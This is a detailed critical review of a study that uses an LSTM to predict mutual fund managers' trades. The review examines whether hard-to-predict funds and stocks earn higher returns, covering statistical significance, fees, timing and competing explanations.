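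The results are better evidence that very predictable managers do badly than that very unpredictable ones do well. After four quarters, returns for Q1 and Q2 are almost level. Returns fall by 0.30 points between Q1 and Q4, then by another 0.48 between Q4 and Q5, the most predictable funds. The Q1 funds build most of their lead early, gaining 0.14 points in the first quarter but only 0.03 in the fourth, while the Q5 funds keep losing about 0.1 points a quarter.

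The five groups average 0.10 points above zero, so the study's funds did slightly better than their categories. The category averages probably include funds that the study leaves out, such as those that closed within seven years, and funds with poor returns are more likely to close. Compared with the average fund in the study, Q1 did 0.26 points better and Q5 did 0.52 points worse.

### Adjusting for risk

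Hard-to-predict funds might earn more simply because they own riskier kinds of stock. To check this, Cohen and colleagues used factor models, which estimate how much of a return comes from common traits of stocks. The simplest of their models has three factors:

$$r_t = \alpha + b\,M_t + s\,S_t + v\,V_t + \text{error}_t$$

Here $r_t$ is a group's return in period $t$. $M_t$ is the stock market's return minus that of Treasury bills, $S_t$ is the return of small companies minus that of large ones, and $V_t$ is the return of cheap stocks minus that of expensive ones. The regression estimates how strongly the group's return moves with each factor, and $\alpha$ is the average return that the factors don't explain. A four-factor version adds momentum to these three factors, and a five-factor version instead adds company profitability and investment.

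| Over four quarters | Q1 | Q5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 0.37 | −0.45 | 0.82 |
| Three factors | 0.37 | −0.44 | 0.81 |
| Four factors | 0.31 | −0.48 | 0.78 |
| Five factors | 0.37 | −0.41 | 0.78 |

Adjusting for these common risks hardly changes the gap, so they don't explain it. In the five-factor model, however, returns no longer fall steadily as funds become easier to predict, since Q2's alpha is 0.11 and Q3's is 0.25. The unadjusted figures differ slightly from those in the earlier table, and Cohen and colleagues don't explain why.

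### How certain the gap between funds is

A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, the amount the estimate would typically vary by chance. Researchers usually treat a result as unlikely to be luck if its t-statistic is above about 2. The four-quarter gap of 0.79% has a t-statistic of 3.05, so by this standard it looks unlikely to be luck.

However, the four-quarter periods overlap. A period that starts in January shares nine of its twelve months with the one that starts in April, so the two provide much less information than two separate years would. Cohen and colleagues correct for this in a later regression, but they don't mention a correction for the quintiles.

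The one-quarter gap allows a rough check of the four-quarter gap's published t-statistic of 3.05, because one-quarter periods don't overlap. The one-quarter gap is 0.23% with a t-statistic of 2.13, so its standard error is about 0.11. If funds mostly stay in the same quintile and luck in one quarter has no bearing on the next, the four-quarter gap would have a standard error of about 0.43 and a t-statistic of about 1.8. Ignoring the overlap between four-quarter periods would give a t-statistic of about 3.7. The published figure is closer to this uncorrected one, though it could be right if funds often change quintile or if good and bad quarters tend to offset each other.

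The later regression relates each fund's four-quarter peer-adjusted return to its prediction accuracy. Ten more points of accuracy is associated with a return about 0.09 percentage points lower, with a t-statistic of 2.06 after the correction for overlap. If accuracy follows a bell curve with the study's spread, the average Q5 fund is about 40 points easier to predict than the average Q1 fund, and the regression implies a return gap of 0.34 percentage points. That is less than half the gap between the quintiles, perhaps because the regression covers fewer funds. Accuracy alone explains only about 0.5% of the differences in funds' returns, so it would be a poor way to pick a single fund.

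A fund's quarterly accuracy score depends partly on luck, so some funds end up in the wrong quintile. These mistakes work in the study's favour, because they mix the groups and make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

### Beating peers and beating the market

The quintile returns can't support Klement's claim that hard-to-predict managers tend to beat the broader market, because they are relative to other funds.

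Cohen and colleagues seem to have calculated the alphas from peer-adjusted returns, so the alphas rule out certain reasons for beating other funds but don't show whether any fund beat the market. The "excess return" they start from is 0.37% a year for Q1 and −0.45% for Q5, almost the same as the peer-adjusted figures. Returns above those of Treasury bills would have been several percent a year. Factor models include the market's return, so if the alphas had been calculated from the funds' ordinary returns, a positive alpha would mean that a fund had beaten a mix of investments with the same risks.

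In December 2025, Reuter suggested that the researchers compare alphas rather than style-adjusted returns. The February paper reports alphas, but this only partly follows his suggestion because they are alphas of peer-adjusted returns.

The fund returns appear to be after fees. Cohen and colleagues took them from CRSP and don't mention adding fees back. According to its fund database guide, CRSP calculates returns from a fund's value per share, after management expenses and 12b-1 marketing fees. Subtracting the expense ratio from Q1's 0.36% would therefore count those fees twice. CRSP's returns don't deduct sales loads, the commissions that some funds charge investors who buy or sell. Differences in fees could also explain part of the gap between Q1 and Q5, but the paper doesn't give the average fee for each quintile.

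A 0.36-point lead over peers is enough to beat the market only if those peers trail it by less than that. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross‐Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that US active stock funds together hold close to the whole market, so their high costs lower investors' returns. According to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, they put the shortfall at 0.8 percentage points a year from 1984 to 2006.

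More recent figures vary by type of fund. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) compares active funds with index funds, weighting both by assets. Over the ten years to June 2026, index funds led by 1.3 percentage points a year in the large blend category (large companies, both cheap and fast-growing) and by 2.0 in large growth, while the two were level in large value. Swedroe reports that US active stock funds trailed the S&P 1500 by 2.59 points over the 20 years to 2025 with every fund counted equally, and by 1.47 points with larger funds counted for more.

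Adding 0.36 points to each of these averages gives a rough idea of where a typical Q1 fund would stand:

| Percentage points a year | Average active fund against the market | Fund 0.36 points better than average |
|---|---|---|
| Large value, ten years to June 2026 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| All US stock funds, 1984 to 2006 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Large blend, ten years to June 2026 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| All US stock funds, 20 years to 2025, counted equally | −2.6 | −2.2 |

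None of these averages covers exactly the study's funds and years, but in most cases the lead is too small to make up the shortfall. Research by Bessembinder, Cooper and Zhang comes closer to the study's period, covering nearly 8,000 US stock funds from 1991 to 2020. These funds beat SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, in 47.2% of monthly comparisons, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Mutual Fund Performance at Long Horizons* (2022). Because small monthly shortfalls add up, over two-thirds of the funds trailed SPY after fees when returns were compounded from 1991 to 2020, according to SMU's *Mind the Gap* (2022).

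Cohen and colleagues could test Klement's claim directly by subtracting the return of an index fund from that of each quintile.

### Holdings that the model got wrong

If hard-to-predict funds do better, their advantage might come from the particular decisions that the model failed to predict. To test this, Cohen and colleagues split each fund's stocks every quarter into those for which the model predicted the trade direction correctly and those for which it didn't:

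| Percent a year | Wrongly predicted | Correctly predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 7.98 | 7.07 | 0.91 |
| Three-factor alpha | 1.90 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Four-factor alpha | 2.18 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| Five-factor alpha | 0.62 | −0.46 | 1.08 |

The wrongly predicted stocks did better. In one sentence the researchers write the opposite, that the "Correct Predictions Portfolio outperforms" over nearly the entire period, but this must be a mistake. The sentence describes a chart whose caption defines the gap between the two portfolios as incorrect minus correct, and the researchers write that this gap rises through the period.

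Cohen told Bloomberg that the trades the model can't predict are "where genuine alpha lives", according to Advisor Perspectives. The table only partly supports this. In the three- and four-factor models, the correctly predicted stocks have positive alphas too. The alphas are also based on stock returns before the fund's fees. In the five-factor model, even the wrongly predicted stocks' alpha of 0.62% is about half the average expense ratio.

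The difference in returns between holdings is also too small to explain the whole gap between funds. If the model gets 40 more predictions in every hundred wrong for a Q1 fund than for a Q5 fund, and wrongly predicted stocks earn 0.91 points more, the Q1 fund should be ahead by about 0.36 points a year. The actual gap is 0.79 points. Other factors, such as fees, position sizes or trading within the quarter, would have to account for the rest.

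This comparison has the paper's most impressive t-statistic for returns, 12.41, which is almost certainly much too high. Cohen and colleagues treat each fund in each quarter as a separate observation, giving them tens of thousands, but the funds own many of the same stocks. If the model is wrong about Apple for 150 funds and Apple rises by 20%, they count that one event 150 times.

The average returns show how large the effect can be. The wrongly predicted stocks' 7.98% has a t-statistic of 61.59, which would mean that the average return on stocks over three decades was known to within about a quarter of a percentage point. In the researchers' ranking of stocks across all funds, which seems to count each quarter once, a group with almost the same return (7.88%) has a t-statistic of 3.79, because its standard error is 16 times as large. Dividing the difference's t-statistic of 12.41 by 16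 would leave 0.8, but that would overcorrect, because a rise in the whole market lifts both halves of a portfolio and cancels out of the difference. The usual remedy would be to average the difference across funds each quarter and calculate the t-statistic from those quarterly averages, a little over a hundred in all.

Counting every fund in every quarter also gives more weight to quarters with more funds. Subtracting the excess return from the return gives an average Treasury bill rate of 1.49% in the table for holdings and 2.23% in the table ranking stocks. The rates most likely differ because the sample had more funds in years when interest rates were low. So 7.98% isn't what an investor would have earned by holding the wrongly predicted stocks throughout the sample period.

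A more basic problem with interpreting the result is that the comparison ignores what the manager did. Suppose the model predicts that a manager will hold a stock, but the manager sells it and the price then rises by 15%. The stock counts as wrongly predicted with a high return, even though selling it was a bad decision. To show that unexpected decisions make money, the researchers would have to separate unexpected purchases from unexpected sales and check that the stocks bought later outperformed the stocks sold.

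### Ranking stocks across all funds

For their third comparison, Cohen and colleagues sorted stocks into quintiles each quarter by the model's average accuracy across all the funds that held each stock. Annual returns fell with each step up in predictability, from 8.71% in the least predictable quintile to 7.88%, 6.75%, 5.77% and finally 4.47% in the most predictable.

| Percent a year (t-statistic) | Least predictable fifth | Most predictable fifth | Difference |
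|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 8.71 (3.85) | 4.47 (1.73) | 4.24 (5.74) |
| Three-factor alpha | 2.69 (1.53) | −1.74 (0.85) | 4.43 (6.08) |
| Four-factor alpha | 3.25 (1.78) | −0.30 (0.15) | 3.56 (5.12) |
| Five-factor alpha | 1.75 (0.92) | −2.11 (0.95) | 3.86 (4.96) |

The difference of 4.24 points, or $424 a year on $10,000, is by far the largest return result in the paper. Cohen and colleagues report that it persists through the whole sample and is, if anything, larger in recent years, which makes it less likely that a few unusual quarters in the 1990s produced it.

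Neither the most nor the least predictable stocks have a clearly significant alpha on their own, though. In the three-factor model, the least predictable stocks' alpha of 2.69% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it could easily be zero. The difference between the two groups is much more certain because they tend to rise and fall together, and subtracting one group's returns from the other's removes those shared movements. The result is therefore good evidence that hard-to-predict stocks beat easy-to-predict ones, but weak evidence that they earned more than expected for their risk.

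Earning the full 4.24 points requires buying the least predictable stocks and short-selling the most predictable, which involves borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. Most investors and most mutual funds do little or no short-selling. An investor who bought only the least predictable fifth would have earned 2.0 points a year more than one who bought equal amounts of all five groups.

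Each stock counts equally in these groups, so a company worth $300 million matters as much as Apple. Small companies are probably common at both ends of the ranking because they tend to have few holders. If only one fund holds a stock, the model's accuracy on it that quarter must be 0% or 100%, while the average for a stock with 100 holders is likely to be near 71%. Stocks with few holders would therefore fill the top and bottom fifths largely by chance. This assumes that the researchers averaged the model's accuracy on that particular stock, but their wording could also mean its accuracy on each fund's whole portfolio. Stocks with few holders are often expensive to trade, and large purchases can push up their prices. Weighting the groups by company size would show how much of the difference remains in stocks that a large fund could buy.

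Cohen and colleagues don't deduct trading costs or report how many stocks change group each quarter. If half of the stocks on each side changed every quarter, and each replacement cost 0.5% of the stock's value, trading would cost 2 points a year, 1 on each side, and leave a profit of 2.2 points. If each replacement cost 1%, the profit would fall to 0.2 points, before the cost of borrowing shares.

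Patterns in stock returns also tend to weaken after the years in which researchers found them. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2024) found that about half of the predictability remains outside the original sample period. If the same happened here, the difference would be about 2.1 points before costs. The Harvard study's data end in 2023, so returns since then would provide a fresh test.

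### When the returns are measured

An outsider can find out whether a prediction was right only after funds publish their next holdings. Take a prediction of trades between April and June:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Date of the last holdings that the model receives |
| 1 April to 30 June | Managers make the trades that the model tries to predict |
| 30 June | Date of the holdings that reveal those trades |
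| By 29 August | Funds publish these holdings, and an outsider can score the predictions |

Cohen and colleagues call the returns they measure "future" returns, but it isn't clear whether these start on 1 July, after the trades, or on 1 April, before them.

Several passages suggest 1 July. The researchers write in the introduction that the gap between funds appears "in the first quarter following trading", and in a chart caption they describe the accuracy used for sorting as "lagged".

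The study's notation suggests that the returns start on 1 April. Labels dated March describe trades from April to June, so accuracy dated March also refers to those trades. The return tables cover quarter 0 to quarter 1. If quarter 0 is March, returns "one quarter ahead" cover April to June, the same months as the trades. Matching accuracy and returns by date would produce this overlap, even unintentionally. For the split between correctly and wrongly predicted holdings, Cohen and colleagues refer only to "quarterly returns each quarter" and don't mention a lag.

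If returns are measured from 1 April, surprises during the quarter could produce the pattern without any foresight by managers. Suppose a drug company announces a successful trial in May and its shares jump 30%. Some managers buy more, and others sell some of a position that has grown too large. The model's data end in March, so many of its predictions are wrong, and the stock ends up with both low accuracy and a high return.

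Bad news could also make predictions fail, but it would lower returns. Surprises could explain the result only if good news disrupts the model's predictions more than bad news does. Cohen and colleagues' findings on earnings surprises suggest that it does, since the model's accuracy is lower with good surprises and higher with bad ones.

If the returns begin on 1 July, this explanation mostly disappears, because the trades come before the returns. An outsider still has to wait until 29 August to learn which funds were hard to predict. Assuming that returns build up evenly within each quarter, this is what would remain of the four-quarter results:

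| | Returns begin 1 July | Returns begin 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Months already over by 29 August | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Gap between Q1 and Q5 still to come | 0.64 points | 0.40 points |
| Q1's lead over peers still to come | 0.27 points | 0.15 points |

So an investor who moved $10,000 from an average fund to a Q1 fund at the end of August could have expected to gain $15 to $27 over the rest of the period, less than the $100 that even a 1% sales load would cost.

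The delay is a bigger problem for the ranking of stocks, because the researchers report its returns for only one quarter. If that quarter begins on 1 July, only September is left by the time an outsider can rank the stocks. Earning a third of the 4.24 points would bring in about 1.4 points a year, less than the 2 points of trading costs in the cheaper example above. If the quarter begins on 1 April, it is over before an outsider can rank the stocks. The stocks might keep outperforming in later quarters, but Cohen and colleagues don't report whether they do.

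An old accuracy score is more useful for funds than for individual stocks because some funds are consistently easier to predict than others. A realistic test would rank funds at the end of August by their accuracy for April to June, measure returns from September onwards, and repeat this every quarter. Cohen and colleagues could run this test with their existing data, which include monthly fund returns.

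## Telling skill from other explanations

Even if the gap in returns survived a more realistic test, investors would want to know its cause, because an advantage from skill may last, while one from owning a certain kind of stock could end when that kind of stock stops doing well. Cohen and colleagues favour skill as the explanation. In one passage they write that the gap "reflects superior stock-picking ability or market-timing skill", though in another they say only that unpredictable funds "may reflect" managers who adapt quickly or have better information.

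Their reasoning comes from a theoretical model that divides a manager's work into a routine part, $R$, and a non-routine part, $N$:

$$\alpha = A\left[aR^{\rho} + (1-a)N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad N = \theta e$$

Here $e$ is the effort a manager puts into non-routine work and $\theta$ is how much that effort produces. The constants $A$, $a$ and $\rho$ set the manager's overall productivity, the weight on routine work and how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Skilled managers get more out of each unit of effort and find the effort easier, so they do more non-routine work. This makes their trades harder to predict and raises their alpha.

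The equations can't show that unpredictable trades reflect effort, because that is one of their assumptions. Routine work is defined as whatever an AI model can predict, and everything else counts as a product of effort. The equations have no term for careless trades, forced trades or lucky guesses, so a manager who picked stocks at random would count as hard-working. Reuter wrote in his slides that he was "not yet convinced" that unpredictable trades are more likely to be high-effort ones.

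### Why pure luck is a poor explanation

Tay suggested in Singapore that the unpredictable part of a manager's trading might be just random. Cohen called the concern valid, but replied that harder-to-predict decisions earn more after adjusting for risk and have done so for decades.

Adjusting for risk helps to show whether managers simply owned riskier stocks, but a large number of observations is more relevant here because only that can rule out luck. Suppose a manager tosses a coin for each stock every quarter, buying more on heads and selling some on tails. No model could reliably predict these trades, but on average the stocks bought would do no better than the stocks sold, so the fund should match similar funds before costs. If the coin tosses add trades worth 50% of the fund's assets each year, and trading costs 0.3% of the amount traded, the fund should trail similar funds by 0.15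 percentage points a year.

Some funds trading at random would have a very good year by luck, but across about 96 funds a quarter for 28 years, good and bad luck should mostly cancel out. Random trading would therefore leave the hard-to-predict funds slightly behind their peers, but they were ahead.

This makes pure randomness unlikely, but it doesn't prove skill. Luck averages out across funds only if each fund's luck is independent. If many hard-to-predict managers owned the same technology stocks in 1999, their success that year was a single event. A long record helps, but Cohen and colleagues chart the gap over time only for stocks and for correctly and wrongly predicted holdings, not for whole funds. It therefore isn't clear whether the managers' own advantage lasted for decades or came from a few good years.

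Even a lasting advantage could come from something that merely accompanies unpredictable trading, as ChatGPT noted when Reuter asked it for a critique. It also suggested that causality might be reversed, with good returns making managers harder to predict. For example, a successful fund may attract so much new money that its manager has to start investing differently.

Researchers could test for skill by following managers who change jobs. If a manager's old fund becomes easier to predict and starts doing worse, while the new one becomes harder to predict and does better, the advantage probably comes from the manager. The test would take at least five years, because the LSTM needs that many years of trades to learn the manager's habits at the new fund.

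### Trades that investors force on a fund

Managers don't freely choose all their trades. When investors withdraw money, a fund may have to sell stocks its manager would rather keep, and when they add money, it may have to buy stocks its manager wouldn't otherwise choose. In *Investor flows and the assessed performance of open-end mutual funds*, Edelen (1999) found that after accounting for the cost of these trades, the average fund's abnormal return, net of expenses, rose from −1.6% a year to −0.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

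Alexander, Cici and Gibson, in *Does Motivation Matter When Assessing Trade Performance?*, found a way to separate forced trades from chosen ones. They studied 1,400 active US stock funds from 1980 to 2003. Their idea was that a manager who buys a lot of a stock while investors are withdrawing money must really want it. For purchases, they ranked each fund's quarters by:

$$\frac{\text{stock purchases} - \text{net inflow}}{\text{fund assets}}$$

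If a $100 million fund buys $10 million of stock while investors withdraw $8 million, it scores 0.18. If it buys the same amount while investors add $8 million, it scores only 0.02, because most of the purchases may just be putting the new cash to work. Alexander and colleagues used a similar formula for sales, then sorted the trades by dollar value. They compared each stock's return over the next year with that of similar stocks:

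| Trade | Likely motive | Return relative to similar stocks | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large purchase during heavy withdrawals | Manager thinks the stock is cheap | +2.79% | Yes |
| Small purchase during heavy inflows | Fund has cash to invest | −0.41% | No |
| Large sale during heavy inflows | Manager thinks the stock is expensive | −0.66% | No |
| Small sale during heavy withdrawals | Fund needs cash | +1.55% | Yes |

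Managers did well when they chose to buy stocks, but when they had to raise cash, the stocks they sold went on to beat similar ones.

This could explain Cohen and colleagues' result only if forced trades are easy to predict. Reuter thought they might be, in which case a fund whose investors often move money in and out would be predictable and perform poorly, however skilled its manager. But some of Cohen and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since funds were easier to predict when they restricted selling or closed to new investors. If forced trades are hard to predict, they lower the returns of hard-to-predict funds, and the advantage of the trades those managers choose is larger than it looks.

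Researchers could test whether forced trading explains the difference in performance by looking only at large purchases made during heavy withdrawals. If the purchases the LSTM failed to predict still did better than the ones it predicted, forced trading couldn't be the reason.

Alexander and colleagues also tried a simpler method, looking at funds' purchases of stocks they didn't already own and their sales of entire positions. The new purchases beat similar stocks by 0.80% over the next year, and the stocks that funds sold completely trailed by 0.98%. This is some evidence of skill in choosing new stocks, which the 71% score leaves out.

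### Drifting from one style to another

Comparing a fund with its category can make a change of style look like skill. Suppose large value stocks return 6% in a year and large growth stocks return 16%. If a fund in the large value category has moved 30% of its money into growth stocks, and all its stocks are average for their type, it would return 9%, 3 points more than a pure value fund. Its purchases of growth stocks would also be hard to predict from its history as a value fund.

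Reuter suggested comparing alphas partly for this reason, and risk adjustment hardly changes the gap, which is evidence against style drift. But factor models often hold a fund's tilt toward value or growth constant over the whole period, and Cohen and colleagues don't mention letting it vary. A stricter test would compare each stock with others of similar size, valuation and recent performance, and update these groups every year. A fund that moved into growth stocks would then have to beat other growth stocks.

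Wermers (2012) used this kind of comparison in *A Matter of Style*. He measured how much each fund's style changed, and separated changes caused by the manager's trades from those that happen without trading, such as when a small company in the fund grows into a large one. The 10% of funds whose managers' trades changed their style the most outperformed the 10% whose trades changed it the least by about 3 percentage points a year before costs, and by about 1.6 points after trading costs and expenses.

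Wermers took this as a sign that some managers can spot cheap stocks of many types, in which case drift would be a result of skill rather than an alternative explanation. An earlier study by Brown and Harlow, which inferred style from funds' returns, found that funds with consistent styles did better, so drift might not help hard-to-predict funds at all.

### Unusual portfolios

A manager whose portfolio resembles few others may find it easier to keep an advantage, because fewer rivals are likely to copy a good idea. Hoberg, Kumar and Prabhala (2014) tested this in a draft of *Mutual Fund Competition, Managerial Skill, and Alpha Persistence*. They placed each fund in a three-dimensional space according to the size, valuation and recent returns of its stocks. A fund's rivals were the other funds within a fixed distance, so some funds had more than 50 rivals and others fewer than ten.

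Among funds with few rivals, those that had done best against their rivals later earned about 4.5 percentage points a year more than those that had done worst. Among funds with many rivals, past success didn't last. Hoberg and colleagues reached the same basic conclusion in the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2018.

If this explains Cohen and colleagues' result, hard-to-predict managers should do better mainly when they have few close rivals. Funds in crowded categories are slightly harder to predict, which suggests otherwise, since Hoberg and colleagues found lasting success only where competition was low. But the number of funds in a category is a poor measure of how many close rivals a fund has. Fewer than a quarter of the rivals Hoberg and colleagues identified were in the same group as the fund under Lipper, a standard classification similar to Morningstar's.

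Cohen and colleagues could repeat their comparison using each fund's closest rivals instead of its Morningstar category. They could also check whether predictability still matters among funds with the same number of rivals.

### A manager's best ideas

A fund's largest positions are the hardest to predict, and they may also be its best investments. *Best Ideas* (Antón, Randolph Cohen and Polk, 2021) identified the stock in which each manager seemed to have the most confidence, which was the one the manager had overweighted the most after allowing for its risk. From 1983 to 2018, these stocks beat both the market and the rest of the managers' portfolios by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points a year, while most of the other stocks didn't do significantly better than expected. The typical best idea made up 10.6% of the fund.

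This could link surprise to returns within a portfolio even if the surprising trades themselves were no better than the others. The LSTM would mispredict the best ideas more often, so the wrongly predicted group would contain more of them.

However, the effect is probably too small to explain the whole difference. Take a fund with 60 stocks, five of which are best ideas that earn 3 points a year more than the rest. Suppose the model is right about 60% of the best ideas and 72% of the other stocks:

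| | Wrongly predicted | Correctly predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best ideas | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Other stocks | 15.4 | 39.6 |
| Best ideas as a share of the group | 11.5% | 7.0% |

The wrongly predicted group would earn only about 0.13 points more (4.5% of 3 points), compared with the 0.91 points Cohen and colleagues found. Even if the model correctly predicted only half of the best ideas, and the best ideas earned 4.5 points more, the difference would be about 0.4 points.

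A more precise test would compare wrongly and correctly predicted stocks of the same rank, such as funds' third-largest holdings. If the difference disappeared, investors could find the better stocks by looking at the top of a fund's published list, without a neural network.

### Earlier measures of distinctive managers

Several earlier studies had found that distinctive managers do better. The closest forerunner is a 2007 study by Marcin Kacperczyk and Amit Seru, which Cohen and colleagues don't cite. Kacperczyk and Seru measured how much of the change in a fund's holdings they could explain by changes in public information, such as analysts' recommendations. Managers who relied more on public information did worse. Kacperczyk and Seru reasoned that skilled managers have information of their own and so react less to public information. Their measure, like the LSTM's accuracy, depends on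 how well an outsider can explain a manager's trades, and it gives a similar result by a much simpler method.

The return gap, introduced in 2008, instead measures whether a fund's trading helped its returns. If a fund's published holdings would have returned 10% and the fund earned 10.5% before expenses, its return gap is 0.5 percentage points. Kacperczyk, Sialm and Zheng found that funds with a high return gap tended to do well later. Sorting funds by both predictability and return gap, as Reuter suggests, could distinguish skilled managers from erratic ones. Both kinds of manager may be hard to predict, but only the skilled ones should have a consistently positive return gap.

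Sorting by both measures could also test Cohen and colleagues' suggestion that markets may anticipate predictable funds' strategies and quickly price them in. If other traders buy just before a predictable fund does, the fund pays more for its stocks and its return gap should fall.

In *Mutual Fund's R-super-2 as Predictor of Performance*, Amihud and Goyenko (2013) used R², the share of the variation in a fund's returns that a factor model explains. A fund that closely follows common types of stock might have an R² of 0.97, and one that makes unusual choices might have 0.80. Funds with a lower R² did better. Those in the lowest fifth by R² and the highest fifth by past alpha later earned an alpha of 3.8% a year.

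The R² results don't fully match the LSTM results. Amihud and Goyenko found that R² was lower for funds with long-serving managers, meaning those funds were more distinctive, and higher for large funds. Cohen and colleagues found that managers become easier to predict as their tenure grows and that funds become harder to predict as they get larger. This may be partly because Amihud and Goyenko compared different funds, while Cohen and colleagues compared each fund with itself over time. The two measures can also differ because a manager can own unusual stocks and trade them regularly, or own ordinary stocks and trade them erratically.

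The result for R² may not reflect skill. In *Better Performance of Mutual Funds with Lower R2's*, Matallín-Sáez (2023) also found that funds with a low R² did better, but he found the same pattern in artificial portfolios that had no manager. Stocks that moved independently of the market had higher returns in his data, so any portfolio that held many of them had both a low R² and good performance.

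Someone could run a similar check on the Harvard study by creating artificial funds that own the same stocks as real ones but trade them by a fixed rule with some randomness. If the artificial funds that the LSTM predicted worst also earned the most, the cause would have to be the stocks. This is a serious possibility, because the study's largest difference in returns is between types of stock, not between managers.

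### The dispute over active share

The best-known of these measures is active share, the percentage of a fund's portfolio that differs from its benchmark index. It is 0% for a perfect index fund and 100% for a fund that owns nothing in the index. Martijn Cremers and Antti Petajisto introduced it in 2009 and reported that funds with the highest active share beat their benchmarks even after expenses. Swedroe described what happened next in a 2017 article for the investment firm Alpha Architect.

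Petajisto added six more years of data in 2013 and found that the most active stock pickers had beaten their benchmarks by 1.26% a year after fees. Three researchers at AQR, an investment firm, then examined the same database and noticed that most funds with high active share bought small companies, while most with low active share bought large ones. Small-company indices had poor risk-adjusted returns over the period, which made them easier to beat. Among funds with the same index, those with high active share had better returns for about half of the indices and worse returns for the other half. Petajisto replied that the original papers had already addressed AQR's main claims.

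Researchers at BlackRock, which sells index funds, looked at 2010 to 2015, after the original study's data ended, and found that funds with higher active share did worse. Cremers himself gave Swedroe figures for 2002 to 2015, in which the fifth of funds with the highest active share no longer had a positive alpha. Their alpha was −0.50% a year, still better than the −1.05% for the lowest fifth.

Cohen and colleagues avoid part of AQR's criticism by comparing each fund with others in its category, so small-company funds are compared with one another. They could also rank funds by predictability within each category to see whether the result holds in most categories or only a few. They can't yet answer the other criticism, because their data end in 2023 and nobody has published a test on later years.

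The researchers did check whether predictability is just another form of active share, by adding active share to their regression of four-quarter returns on accuracy:

| | Accuracy alone | With active share | With active share and past returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on accuracy | −0.86 | −1.01 | −1.03 |
| t-statistic | 2.06 | 2.38 | 2.70 |

After accounting for active share, a fund whose prediction accuracy is one standard deviation (14 points) higher earns about 0.14 percentage points less over the year, or $14 on $10,000. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.02 to 0.26 points.

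The coefficient becomes slightly more negative when active share is added. Since funds with higher active share had higher returns in this regression, this implies that they were, if anything, a little easier to predict. So the LSTM's accuracy measures something other than active share, and unusual portfolios, at least by this measure, don't explain why hard-to-predict funds did better. The last column also weakens the case for reverse causality, because predictability is still associated with performance among funds with similar returns over the past quarter and year.

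### Human judgement and machine bias

Klement argued in his Reuters column that human managers can still win where an investment decision requires qualitative judgement. For example, a manager might decide that a new chief executive is unlikely to fix a struggling company, a conclusion that would be hard to reach from past prices and accounts.

Klement also drew on a study by Bini and colleagues, who tested language models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Large advanced models often answered rationally when they had to form a belief, such as estimating a probability, but more advanced models behaved more like people, including in their biases, when the task involved preferences, such as choosing between gambles.

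The LSTM learns a manager's habits, including mistakes, but doesn't choose investments, so we can learn little about it from these results. If a manager always sells successful stocks too early, the LSTM can learn to predict those sales. Predictable managers might therefore do badly because they repeat their mistakes, even if unpredictable managers have no special judgement.

*Mimicking Finance* doesn't test Klement's explanation. Because the LSTM receives no news, some of the trades it fails to predict may be routine reactions to announcements. Researchers could test the explanation by adding announcements and news to the inputs. If many of the surprising trades became predictable and the gap in returns disappeared, the managers' advantage would have come from information that a machine can also use. If the gap remained, qualitative judgement would be a more convincing explanation, though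 not the only one.

### Funds that trade in line with machine forecasts

Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025) seem at first to have found the opposite of Cohen and colleagues. In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, they trained a neural network to forecast stock returns from company data, over 2 million financial filings, 697 million news articles and about 261,000 transcripts of earnings calls. They measured how closely each US stock fund's choices matched the forecasts. A fund scored higher if it held more of the stocks with good forecasts than its benchmark did, and less of those with bad ones. From 2002 to 2022, the 10% of funds that matched the forecasts best beat the 10% that matched them worst by 2.4 to 3.0 percentage points a year after adjusting for risk.

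The two results are compatible because Hu and colleagues' network predicts which stocks will do well, while the LSTM predicts how a particular manager will trade. A manager who follows good forecasts may make trades that are hard for the LSTM to predict, since the forecasts change with news that is not in the LSTM's inputs.

But the funds that matched the forecasts best in Hu and colleagues' study also tended to be small, with low turnover and low expenses. Cohen and colleagues found that a fund is easier to predict when it is smaller, trades less and charges a lower management fee. Some of Hu and colleagues' most successful funds may therefore be fairly predictable, which would weaken the view that skill lies mainly in unpredictable decisions. This evidence is only suggestive, because Cohen and colleagues' results come from changes within each fund rather than comparisons between funds.

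Hu and colleagues' findings also complicate those of Kacperczyk and Seru, who found that relying on public information was associated with poor returns. In the newer study, funds did well when their choices agreed with a machine's analysis of public information. Hu and colleagues think that better technology has made such information more valuable. Forecasts made with simpler models, or from numbers or text alone, gave less than half the advantage.

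It isn't certain that these funds used machine learning. In slides discussing the paper, Zhu (2026) asked whether skilled managers might come up with the same good ideas without it. Zhu suggested repeating the study with data from about 1970 to 1990, before funds could have used these methods. If funds that matched the forecasts also did well in that period, the managers' skill would explain their performance. Hu and colleagues have some evidence that machine learning played a part, since fund companies with more AI specialists tended to match the forecasts better, as did the few funds that advertise their use of AI.

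Nobody has yet scored the same funds on both measures. The most informative group would be funds whose trades are easy to predict but match the return forecasts. If these funds beat their peers, it would show that a manager can do well by consistently following a good method, and that predictability alone is not a sign of low skill.

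## Applying the result to fees, fund choice and jobs

Cohen and colleagues begin their paper with the principle that nobody should earn a premium for work that others can replicate "in a low-cost way". If a program that costs $50 does a task as well as an employee who costs $500,000, competition should push the price of the task toward $50. But fund managers' pay can fall for this reason only if investors or employers can tell which part of the job can be done cheaply, and somebody offers to do that part for less.

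### How weak managers hide among strong ones

The researchers' theory assumes that before AI, investors see only a manager's total activity, not how much of it is routine. Suppose a skilled manager does 1 unit of routine work and 1 unit of non-routine work, for a total of 2. A weak manager who does only 0.1 units of non-routine work can reach the same total by doing 1.9 units of routine work, which is easier. Investors can't tell the two managers apart, so they pay them the same. The skilled manager then gains nothing from the harder work, and both end up trading mostly by routine.

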